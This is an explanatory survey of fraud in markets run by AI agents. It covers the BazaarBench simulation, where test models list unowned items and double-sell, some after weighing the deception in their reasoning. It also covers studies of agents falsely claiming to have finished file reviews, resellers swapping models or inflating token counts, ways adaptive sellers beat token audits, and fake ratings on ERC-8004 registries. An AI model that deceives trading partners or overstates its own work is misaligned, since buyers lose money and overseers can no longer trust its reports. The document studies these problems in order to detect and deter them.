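Erlei and Meub's sellers could cheat only by choosing from a short list of options. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom in a simulated second-hand marketplace, where they could post listings, haggle, send messages and arrange to meet. The agents traded goods rather than services, but the simulator kept its own record of each item's owner and condition, so the researchers could check every sale against it.

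The experiment began with three markets, which ran for 30 simulated days. Each had 100 agents running on a single model, with stock drawn from real eBay listings. Copies of each market then ran for seven more days, with one of five test models controlling the same 20 agents in each copy. There were 45 copies, one for each combination of the five models, three markets and three sets of instructions.

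- The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully.
- The deadline instructions added targets, such as completing three sales within five days.
- The adversarial instructions told agents to get money out of other traders, for instance by listing items they didn't own. The honesty rules stayed in the prompt, so the agents had conflicting orders.

Wang and colleagues counted a sale as committed once the seller had accepted an offer or the two sides had arranged a meeting or shipment. Under ordinary instructions, in 141 of the test agents' 916 committed sales (15.4%), both sides confirmed the deal even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller claimed. Under adversarial instructions, this happened in 370 of 1,109 committed sales (33.4%).

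The models differed widely around that average. GPT-5.4 went from 13.9% to 55.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 19.7% to 41.4%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 17.5% to 31.1%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini rose by only three points and one point, which could be chance. Even under ordinary instructions, though, GPT-5.4 mini tried to list items it didn't own 22 times, the same number as under adversarial instructions.

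Nobody had told the agents behind the 15.4% figure to cheat, so it needs as much explanation as the 33.4%. In 126 of the 141 bad sales, the item had already gone to another buyer. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several people, for a total of 71 attempts. With deadlines, the total rose to 107.

The marketplace made it easy to sell the same item twice because it didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Sellers could see their existing deals, but no field marked an item as promised. One GPT-5.5 agent promised its only tablet to a buyer for $27 and then offered it to a second buyer as a backup. It noted that the two meetings were "creating a potential double sale situation which is problematic", and then confirmed both sales. A provider of computing time could also sell the same hour on a machine twice. An operator could prevent many of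 these cases by reserving the item or the hour as soon as the seller accepts an offer.

### What inspection would change

The test agents' average simulated earnings rose from $20 a week to $33, apparently because of adversarial instructions. Most of the increase came from selling things they had never held.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings as if inspection worked perfectly. In their market, a buyer could inspect an item at a meeting before confirming the purchase, but couldn't inspect a shipped item. If a buyer had inspected an item and the simulator's records showed that it was unavailable or overstated, the researchers treated the sale as cancelled and removed the seller's earnings from it. This nearly closed the gap, with earnings of $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under adversarial ones. For GPT-5.4, the model most prone to cheating, cheating would have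 cut earnings from $21.95 to $6.85.

In the simulation, inspection hardly ever exposed anything because the tool returned a quality score stored with the listing and didn't check the seller's actual stock. Wang and colleagues' recalculation assumes that inspection never fails, and it cancels 1,422 sales across all the runs. In 1,407 of those sales, the buyer had seen a score that agreed with the seller's claim.

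It also assumes that buyers cancel when they find a problem, and some evidence supports this. In 38 deals under adversarial instructions, inspection returned a score below the advertised condition. Buyers cancelled 31 of them and completed six.

The recalculation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, and it leaves out returns, refunds and disputes. Sellers who faced working inspections might switch to shipping, and all 14 of the bad sales that remained after the recalculation under adversarial instructions were shipped. The original gap between $20 and $33 depends on which sales are counted. The earnings measure ignores repeat sales of an item that has already gone to someone else, which were the most common problem under ordinary instructions. It also excludes sales with implausibly high recorded costs, and if those sales are included, the gap is no longer distinguishable from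 zero.

The result may apply to services that a buyer can check as easily as they could inspect a phone at a meeting, but it provides little evidence about credence services.

### Fraud and mistaken reports of success

A buyer who pays $40 for a half-cleaned file loses the same amount whether the provider planned to cheat or its agent wrongly reported that the job was finished. The remedies differ, however. Deterring a rogue provider requires a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable, while an honest firm needs to find out that its agent's reports are wrong and fix them.

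Wrong reports are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of which files it had opened. They did not press the agents to lie and made no judgement about intent.

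In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as reading a file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

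Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates overstate how often it occurs in routine work. They suggest that training may reward a convincing report whether or not the work is complete, but they didn't test this. They also tested delegation, which matters in a market where providers hire other providers. When they required six of the models to use helper agents, the agents covered more files. But when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

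Similar errors occur in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had repaired a database, but its repair routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that 10.3% of the reports described an agent misrepresenting what it had done.

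A false claim of delivery is therefore weak evidence of fraud on its own. The provider's instructions and the agent's recorded reasoning are better evidence. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial condition, GPT-5.4 tried 746 times to list an item it didn't own or to overstate an item's condition, and in 649 of these cases it had considered the deception beforehand in its reasoning. The 71 attempts at double-promising under ordinary instructions look much more like confusion. The agent's reasoning didn't mention the conflict in 32 of them and was missing in 15. But the agent did consider the conflict in the other 24, so those can't all be oversights. The available reasoning is also only a summary or a short note.

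Yang and colleagues built a detector that classified reports as faithful or unfaithful with a score of 93%, averaged over the two classes, but it needs the agent's full work record. A buyer in a real market rarely sees that record, and a rogue provider could refuse to share it or forge it.

The buyer can still check the result to find out whether the work was done, without having to determine why it is missing. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tried this on a live data-storage service, where agents had 30 seconds to copy a file to another site or delete it everywhere. A separate program that the agents couldn't influence kept checking the storage and decided whether the task was complete.

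Some agents gave a site's everyday name where the service needed an internal code. The service accepted the request, but the file didn't move. In other trials, the researchers slowed the connection by 35 seconds, so an agent could do everything correctly and still miss the deadline. Common ways of judging completion, including the agent's own report, passed some tasks that had missed the deadline and failed some that had met it. When the separate program made the final decision on completion, later checks confirmed every completion it had approved.

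The program also looked for the cause of a failure. If the agent had never made a valid request, the program sent it back to try again with the right code. If the service was slow, the program waited. This distinguishes between kinds of honest failure, but Orzechowski and colleagues didn't consider an agent trying to evade the check. Their program also tests only the conditions someone wrote down beforehand, so a data cleaner could pass and still have deleted the wrong customers.

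## Cheating in the sale of AI model access

Many agents have to buy access to the language model they run on. Developers such as OpenAI and Google sell this access directly, while resellers called gateways offer models from many developers through one account. OpenRouter, a large gateway, reports serving more than eight million software developers (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The More It Says, the More You Pay*). Researchers can look for fraud by buying access to the same model from its developer and from a reseller and comparing what they get.

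### How the bill works

Sellers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They set one price for input, which the customer sends, and a higher one for output, which the model writes. Many also give a discount on cached input, which the system has processed recently and can reuse. The bill is

cost = (I − K) × p₁ + K × p₂ + O × p₃

where I is the number of input tokens, K is how many of them are cached, O is the number of output tokens, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the prices of ordinary input, cached input and output.

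In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) put a set of test questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test used 139,025 input tokens, 67,705 of them cached, and 201,060 output tokens. At OpenAI's prices, that comes to $2.27: $0.18 for uncached input at $2.50 per million tokens, $0.08 for cached input at $1.25, and $2.01 for output at $10.

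The first fraud is model substitution. A reseller that charges $2.27 to run this job on GPT-4o has to pay OpenAI about that much. If it secretly uses a model that costs a tenth as much per token, it can send the customer the same invoice, pay 23 cents, and keep $2.04.

The second is token inflation, which takes two forms. A seller can make the model write more than the job needs and report the token count accurately. Doubling the length of the GPT-4o answers would raise the bill from $2.27 to $4.28. A seller can also report tokens that the model never produced. This is easiest with reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. Customers pay for these notes but usually see at most a summary of them.

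*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows the record of a real request to OpenAI's o4-mini. The answer was 326 tokens long, but the bill covered 2,950 output tokens because the model had also produced 2,624 hidden ones. At an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 such requests would cost $29.50. If the seller overstated the hidden tokens by 30%, the customer would pay $37.37 for the same answers.

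### What researchers got when they bought access

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. The researchers found 17, whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

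They tested eight models at each of three popular services. Their main method was fingerprinting, which sends chosen questions to a service and compares the answers with a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was a different model from the one on sale. Six look like downgrades. For example, two services sold "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four other cases, the best match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, so saving money is an unlikely motive for those. In the last case, it was another version of the same DeepSeek model.

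The researchers also tested the method on six services of their own, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one mismatch on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the 11 mismatches. However, real services may be harder to classify than those in the lab.

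A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee quality. Fingerprinting identified the model sold by all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through each of them, compared with 84% when bought from Google. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why accuracy was so much lower through the resellers.

Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways with a classifier trained on answers from 24 models. When they requested GPT-4o, the classifier identified it in 98% of the answers bought directly from OpenAI, 95% of those from the best gateway and 47% of those from the worst. For GPT-5, it did so in 97% of OpenAI's answers and 13% of those from the same worst gateway. They also held 25-turn conversations and tested near the end whether the model could still recall earlier information. GPT-4o passed in all five conversations through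 OpenAI, but in only one of five through one gateway. That gateway may have used a weaker model, or it may have cut the earlier part of the conversation to reduce what it paid for input.

For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied, while two overcharged, by 7.6% and 62.8%. The larger overcharge turned a bill of $6.81 into $11.09. However, this check relies on the token counts that the gateways reported. One gateway that passed had billed for 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 for the same questions at OpenAI. The gateway may have inflated its count, but a different model or different settings could also explain the difference.

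These two audits are good evidence that some resellers don't deliver the model they advertise. They don't show how common this is across the market, because Zhang and colleagues picked popular unofficial services and Lin and colleagues covered only ten gateways at one point in time. They also don't establish intent, since a configuration mistake or an overloaded server can have the same effect as fraud.

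### Six ways to test a seller

The first two tests below concern which model answered, and the next three concern the number of tokens. Attested hardware can help with both.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it checks | Main cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output comparison | Answers from the seller and from a trusted copy of the model | Whether both sets of answers follow the same statistical pattern | Often hundreds of queries | A trusted source of the model, but not the seller |
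| Token probabilities | The seller's reported probabilities and a private copy of the model | Whether the copy assigns the same probabilities | Running the model oneself | The seller, by reporting probabilities |
| Length probe | 20 questions, each asked in two forms | Whether asking for more detail lengthens the answers | 40 queries | Nobody |
| Reasoning-length estimate | The prompt, answer and reported token count, plus training examples | Whether the reported count is close to a prediction | Training a small model | The seller, by releasing examples of its hidden reasoning |
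| Committed token count | A cryptographic record of the hidden reasoning | Whether sampled pieces belong to the record and suit the answer | Making a record for every answer | The seller and a trusted auditor |
| Attested hardware | A signed statement from the processor and a known fingerprint of the model | Which model and software ran | 3% to 16% in speed, in one small test | The seller, the chip maker and whoever publishes the fingerprint |

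### Checking which model answered

Asking a model for its name is a poor way to check which model a provider is serving. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that open models often gave a false name when instructed to. Even true answers named only the model's family and developer, so a cheaper model from the same family would give the same answer.

Comparing outputs works better. Even an honest model gives different answers to the same prompt, so the tester needs many answers from both the seller and a trusted copy, produced with the same settings. Cai and colleagues used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which can be written as

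D = E[k(t, t′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(t, s)]

Here t and t′ are answers from the trusted copy, s and s′ are answers from the seller, k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average over many pairs. Suppose two trusted answers agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two of the seller's. If a trusted answer and a seller's answer also agree at 20 on average, D is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, as it should be if both come from the same model. If they agree at only 12, D is 20 + 20 − 24 = 16.

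Chance alone can push D above zero, so the tester mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ. With this threshold, an honest seller has about a 5% chance of failing.

The hardest substitute to detect was a quantised copy of the right model, which stores its numbers less precisely and so costs less to run. On smaller models, the test's detection rate for a complete switch to a quantised copy was usually only about 5%, no better than chance. The test did better on larger models, but its detection rate also fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy.

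Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better. Cai and colleagues found that they were about 50% accurate at distinguishing a full-precision model from its quantised copy. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had been about 98% accurate at distinguishing unrelated models, and about 80% accurate at distinguishing larger and smaller models of one family.

The substitutes that are hardest to detect often do the least harm. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantised on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. But the smaller Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on a maths test when quantised. The customer may also have paid full price for a model that is cheaper to run.

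Exam scores can also miss larger differences. The model that one shadow service sold as GPT-4o mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models directly, the models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on hard science questions, close enough for a customer to overlook the difference, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition maths.

Catching a seller that swaps models only some of the time takes more queries, and the customer may not know how many. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes IRIS, a method that first estimates how many queries an audit needs, then uses the returned text to estimate the share of traffic sent to a substitute model. The second step works only if the substitute is already in IRIS's library.

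Token probabilities carry more information than text. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next one, and some sellers report the highest of these. If a seller reports a probability of 0.62 for the next token, a customer with its own copy of the model can run the same text through it and check for the same value. A consistent gap across many tokens suggests that the seller is running a different model, possibly just a quantised version of the advertised one.

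The comparison is never exact, because different chips and software produce slightly different probabilities, especially for the first few tokens. The test also requires the seller to report probabilities, and four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 reported none, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service. Customers can't run their own copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, so the test is mainly useful for open models.

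### Checking how many tokens the job used

Sellers can easily pad a model's answers in ways that are hard for customers to notice. In a laboratory demonstration on their own machines, Chen and colleagues altered four open models in five ways that a customer could not see. Every alteration made the average answer at least ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

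A test for padding sends the service each question twice, once normally and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. An honest service should give a much longer answer the second time. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so its second answer grows less. A question scores 2 if the second answer is no longer than the first, 1 if it is up to 60% longer, and 0 if it is longer still. The test uses 20 questions and flags the service if the three highest scores add up to at least 3.

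In the lab, this caught 85.1% of padding services, averaged over sellers that padded anywhere from none to all of their answers. With 50 questions, it caught 94.4%. The false alarm rate for the unaltered models averaged 0.02% with 20 questions. The highest rate was 7.3%, for one model given an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

Chen and colleagues then tested 15 third-party services selling OpenAI models and flagged seven. They say this does not prove deliberate padding, and their results give further reason for caution. Six of the seven scored exactly 3, the lowest total that triggers a flag. The flags also varied with the model being sold. All four services selling GPT-4o mini scored 0, while six of the eight selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini were flagged. The researchers had set the 60% threshold using open models, so the newer GPT models may respond differently to a request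 for more steps. Running the test on the same models bought directly from OpenAI would help show whether they do.

Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the customer has no text to count. Wang and colleagues built PALACE, a system that estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. It uses a small language model trained on examples in which the full reasoning is visible. PALACE flags the seller's reported count if it is too far from the estimate.

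PALACE's estimates are rough. Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 33% of the true number, and in the example they highlight, 63.8% of estimates were. For the o4-mini request with 2,624 hidden tokens, anything from about 1,760 to 3,490 would count as correct, so a 30% overcharge on a single request could easily go unnoticed. Adding up many requests can help, but only if the errors aren't all in the same direction. The researchers trained PALACE on reasoning from open DeepSeek models. To train it for a commercial model, the seller would have to release genuine examples of the model's reasoning, which it may not want competitors to see.

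A cryptographic commitment is meant to hold the seller to its token count. In a system called CoIn, the seller divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens, computes a short code, or hash, from each, and combines the hashes into a single code that it gives to an auditor. Changing a block would change this combined code. The auditor asks to see a few blocks, checks that they match the combined code, and uses language models to judge whether their content fits the rest of the reasoning and the answer. This proves that the seller had a text of the stated length when it computed the combined code, but not that the model wrote that text while answering the question.

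### How adaptive sellers defeat the token audits

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest seller that knows how the audit works. Against CoIn, they inflated the hidden token count by an average of 1,469% without being detected, enough to raise an honest $100 bill to $1,569. They then considered an obvious fix to the audit and, after adapting to it, could still inflate the count by up to 985%.

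PALACE allowed undetected inflation of 247% when the seller supplied its training data. With clean training data, a seller could still raise the estimate by about 30%. A third audit, for services that show the customer all of the reasoning, looks for suspicious patterns in the reported counts. It missed inflation of 50.85%. Customers can't always determine the token count from the text, because the same text can often be divided into tokens in more than one way.

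These results show what a seller could do, but Hoque and colleagues worked with a public dataset and did not catch a commercial seller doing it. They attribute the results to all three audits relying on evidence that the seller produces, such as the reasoning record, the training data or the count itself. They conclude that an audit needs evidence the seller doesn't control, and suggest a rerun of the job by a third party, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or attested hardware. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model, but Cai and colleagues note that these proofs add a great deal of computation for large models.

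### Running the model in attested hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software and model loaded there. The customer checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with a published one. If both checks pass, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the seller about which model is running.

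Cai and colleagues measured how much sealing slows a model by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With one request at a time, the sealed version produced 15% fewer tokens per second, and the first token took 71 milliseconds instead of 65. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy seller operates, it produced only 3% fewer tokens per second, though the first token took 16% longer. This is a small slowdown in exchange for much stronger evidence. But the test used a small model on a single processor, and the largest models need many processors.

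The statement covers only what is inside the sealed area. If the program that adds instructions to the prompt or counts tokens runs outside it, the seller can run the right model and still pad the answer or inflate the bill. Closed models are a further problem because their developers would have to either publish fingerprints and let resellers run the models in sealed hardware, or provide the attestation themselves.

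### What a buyer can verify today

Any buyer can check a bill's arithmetic without the seller's help by multiplying the reported tokens by the published prices. This check would have exposed the 62.8% overcharge. A buyer that can see all the output can also count the tokens and question a large discrepancy.

A buyer can usually tell whether a seller has replaced the advertised model with a very different one, if it can get access to the real model elsewhere for comparison. Zhang and colleagues used 100 queries per service to measure their fingerprinting method's accuracy. The test questions should look like ordinary work, and the buyer should repeat them periodically because a seller can switch models after passing.

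Without attested hardware, a buyer can't reliably confirm that it got the full-precision model, or the right model every time, and it can't verify a count of hidden tokens. Buying directly from the developer prevents a reseller from swapping models, but the buyer still has to trust the developer's count of hidden tokens. Whether the job needed all that reasoning is a credence question that the buyer can't settle with any of these tests, though a spending limit caps the loss.

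Forty test queries are too many for an agent that buys a single answer for a few cents, but a marketplace operator could run the tests once and share the results with every buyer.

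## False reputations and disposable identities

A buyer agent that detects a worthless file or a substituted model can warn other buyers. The warning protects them only if they can still recognise the provider, and it deters the provider only if a bad reputation costs it more than the fraud earns. Software providers can easily change names and invent customers to praise them.

### When losing a good name deters fraud

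On the $40 cleaning job, a provider earns $15 by working honestly and $39 by cheating. If one exposed fraud ends all of the provider's trade, honest work is more profitable when the discount factor δ is about 0.62 or higher.

Now suppose the cheat can return under a new identity that costs F, and buyers treat the newcomer as well as they treated the old provider. Honest work brings in $15 this period, while cheating brings in 39 − F. From the next period on, the provider has the same prospects either way, so the future drops out of the comparison. Honesty pays only when

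15 ≥ 39 − F

which means that F must be at least $24. If a new name costs $1, even a very patient provider gains $23 by cheating on each job. A high F doesn't replace the first condition, because a provider with a discount factor below 0.62 would still do better to cheat once and leave for good.

F must be at least as large as the provider's total gain before buyers warn each other. If buyers catch only half of the bad files, the provider needs a new name half as often, so F must be at least $48. If the provider can sell ten bad files before the first buyer warns anyone, F must be at least $240. An operator can raise F with a registration fee, a bond or a check of the provider's legal identity. Buyers can also raise it by distrusting new providers.

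### The price honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied distrust of newcomers in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They showed that people can still cooperate widely when names are easy to replace, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. A cheat who starts again under a new name has to go through that treatment again.

In the data-cleaning market, buyers might expect every newcomer to do its first job free. A cheat that came back under a new name would spend $25 on the free job and miss the $15 it could have earned in that period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that $40 loss is equivalent to losing $36 today, which is more than the $24 gained by cheating. But an honest newcomer would also have to spend $25 on a free job.

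A discount wouldn't work as well if the buyer pays first. At an introductory price of $25, an honest newcomer makes no profit, but one that sends back reshuffled rows makes $24. A provider that did this under a new name every period would earn more than an established honest one.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than one that imposes dues on newcomers, even though it would be better to welcome newcomers and punish only the guilty. Their proof covers a large population of players who meet at random, live for a limited time, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. Some of the harm from easily replaced identities therefore falls on honest newcomers, unless something outside the model ties people to their names.

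Even mild entry requirements can keep out useful people. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw examined 136 wikis on Fandom.com that began to require user accounts. Low-quality contributions fell, but high-quality ones fell much more, partly because people who already had accounts contributed less. Wiki editors are volunteers, and a provider expecting $15 a job would presumably tolerate more inconvenience, though one selling answers for a few cents might not.

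### A good record as something to cash in

A rogue provider can also build a good record by doing small jobs honestly, making a profit on each, and then cheat when a large order arrives.

A provider with a discount factor of 0.9 that expects one $40 job per period values its future trade at $135. If costs and profits grow in proportion to a job's price, cheating on an order of price P brings in 0.6 × P more than honest work. Cheating therefore pays once P exceeds $225, even if it ends the provider's business. The provider could also accept six $40 jobs at once and cheat on all of them, gaining $144, which is more than its future trade is worth. If it could return immediately under a new identity costing $24, cheating would pay on any order above $40.

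Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, worked out when a better reputation makes fraud more tempting. In their model, a provider's business grows with its score and with the length of its record. An honest provider earns a fraction f of the money customers entrust to it, period after period. A dishonest one takes a larger fraction θ once and starts again from a worse position. When each job changes the reputation only slightly and the provider has posted no bond, temptation rises with reputation if

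θ × (1 − δ) > f

In their simulations, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06, so a provider entrusted with $1,000 per period can take $700 once or earn $60 every period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the $60 stream is worth $600, and a better reputation increases the gain from fraud more than the value of honesty. At 0.95, the stream is worth $1,200, and honesty gains more from a better reputation. For the cleaning job, θ is 39/40 and f is 15/40, and the discount factor at which the two gains are equal is again about 0.62.

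If a provider with 100 five-star ratings receives one star for a fraud, its average drops only to 4.96. Gatta and colleagues found that fraud is more attractive when the provider can keep trading under its old name with a damaged score than when it has to start from nothing. In their simulations, forcing a restart generally reduced the range of reputations at which fraud was profitable. An operator that confirms a fraud should therefore wipe the provider's record or ban the account, rather than just add one bad rating.

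However, they ran those simulations with new identities that start at 1% of the maximum score and record length, so a large penalty for restarting is built in. The model contains no market data and leaves out fake feedback, which a provider could use to rebuild a record in an afternoon. A rogue provider might also be able to buy an established record. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that identities under the ERC-8004 standard are transferable tokens, and feedback is tied to the token's number, whoever owns it. Transfers are public, so a careful buyer agent could check for a recent change of owner.

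### Thirty customers with one owner

Sybil identities are multiple accounts that look independent but that one party controls. The owner can use them to review its own services, submit several bids for the same job, or buy from itself. This last practice, called self-dealing, generates sales figures as well as favorable reviews.

Agoragentic, a marketplace that launched on 28 February 2026, described a case from its third day in which a seller named Revenue Cell 27b3 posted 15 listings at the minimum price of one cent per call. Thirty buyer accounts then appeared in six waves, with eight of the accounts appearing within 34 seconds. In under four hours they made 6,039 paid calls, all to Revenue Cell's listings. These made up 96% of the 6,281 calls in the marketplace's records.

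The payments were real. Each took a cent from a buyer's wallet and put 0.95 cents in the seller's. The same party controlled both wallets, so it lost only the marketplace's cut, which came to about $3 for the whole campaign. Revenue Cell reached the "Audited" tier, which required 100 successful calls, or 5 cents in fees. The marketplace's AI reviewer had approved all 15 listings because the services worked and their descriptions were acceptable. Agoragentic had written software to detect clusters of fake accounts but had not yet scheduled it to run.

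An audit of the database exposed the pattern. The company banned the seller, suspended the 30 buyers and kept the seller's $5 bond. The company reports no customer losses, so this was at most preparation for fraud, and perhaps only an attempt to look busy.

Agoragentic then changed its tiers to count only successful calls, and removed banned accounts from its public figures. It claims these changes would have stopped the inflation of Revenue Cell's reputation. But nearly all of the calls had succeeded, and removing banned accounts helps only after someone has identified which accounts to ban. Requiring separate outside buyers would be more useful, and the company describes this as a next step.

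### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* provides the broadest evidence on ratings. It covers the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The researchers collected every registration and feedback record, the files they linked to, the transaction fees and related x402 payments. They found no working registry for independent checks of work on any of the three chains, so buyers could rely only on identities and feedback.

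| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid profile and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose only feedback came from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
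| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 identities had both a valid profile and a declared service. Most of the rest are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of identities had no link to a profile, as did 37% on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid profile but declared no service. A placeholder isn't evidence of fraud, because a firm may reserve an identity before it needs one, and some platforms register identities in bulk to hand out to users.

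The feedback registry bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. Anyone else can rate it without having bought anything, so an owner can evade the rule by putting a little money in a new wallet and rating the agent from it. To detect this, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet back through its chain of first funders and flagged reviewers whose chains led to the same source. They didn't count smart contracts as sources, because many unrelated people use the same contract.

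A shared funding source doesn't prove shared control, because an exchange or wallet service may fund thousands of unrelated customers. But other evidence points to automation. The largest groups moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 payments there normally use, so most of them can't have been customers who paid that way.

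For Ethereum agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged reviews lowered scores by a median of 11 points. Removing them raised scores by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Self-promotion alone doesn't explain this pattern, so some of the reviewers may have been trying to lower rivals' scores or producing activity for its own sake.

### The price of one rating

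The researchers also calculated how many false ratings would lift an agent's average above 90 out of 100, a threshold they chose to represent a trusted agent. An agent with n ratings averaging m needs

k = n × (90 − m)/(100 − 90)

new ratings of 100, rounded up. A data cleaner with four ratings averaging 80 would need four, at a total cost of about 1.1 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one, which cost $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

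That calculation assumes ratings can't exceed 100, but the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Some of the odd values have an innocent explanation. On Base, 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 recorded an agent's revenue in the field that others used for opinions.

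These costs cover only changing a rating. For a fraud to succeed, a buyer agent would still have to read the score, trust it, hire the provider and pay for something it didn't get. ERC-8004 has no official overall score and warns against averaging feedback from everyone, so a sensible marketplace may ignore the figure the researchers manipulated. The researchers didn't establish whether false ratings had led to any financial loss.

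The median agent on Base had received 259 times as much in payments as one false rating cost, but those payments totaled only 70 cents. The ratio also doesn't measure the money at stake, because a false rating can't steal what an agent has already earned.

### Tying ratings to payments and limiting reviewers

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends accepting a rating only from a wallet that has paid the provider. This would exclude most current reviewers on Base, but not Revenue Cell's 30 customers, who paid for every call they made.

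A payment requirement raises the cost of a false review only by the amount the owner can't recover. If a marketplace keeps 5% of each sale, a fake $40 purchase costs $2, and 12 of them cost $24. If the money goes straight from one wallet to another, as with x402, the cost may be a fraction of a cent. Ling and colleagues found that a fifth of x402 payments went in circles, which shows how easily money can return to its sender. A payment requirement therefore works only if the fee is substantial or there is a way to tell that the buyer and seller are independent.

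Operators can also limit each reviewer's influence. The same study recommends confining ratings to a fixed scale, capping each reviewer's contribution, and replacing the average with the median. One extreme rating can move an average anywhere, while an attacker needs about half of all the ratings to control a median. The median therefore protects a provider with 1,000 genuine customers but does little for a typical agent on Base, where rated agents have 4.3 ratings on average and five more cost 1.4 cents.

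A cap on each wallet also fails if the attacker can open more wallets, so the study proposes a cap on each funding source. This assumes the operator can trace the money. An attacker who knows the rule can fund each wallet through a different route, while honest customers of one exchange may have to share a single vote. The study leaves testing these repairs to future work.

### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

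Even honest reviewers may not know whether the work was good. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that an operator can apply to sellers when it sees complaints but can't check the sellers' claims. Their simulated sellers are language-model agents that write product listings and can invent features to win customers. Some misled buyers complain, and a few satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

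After each round, the operator lowers a seller's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

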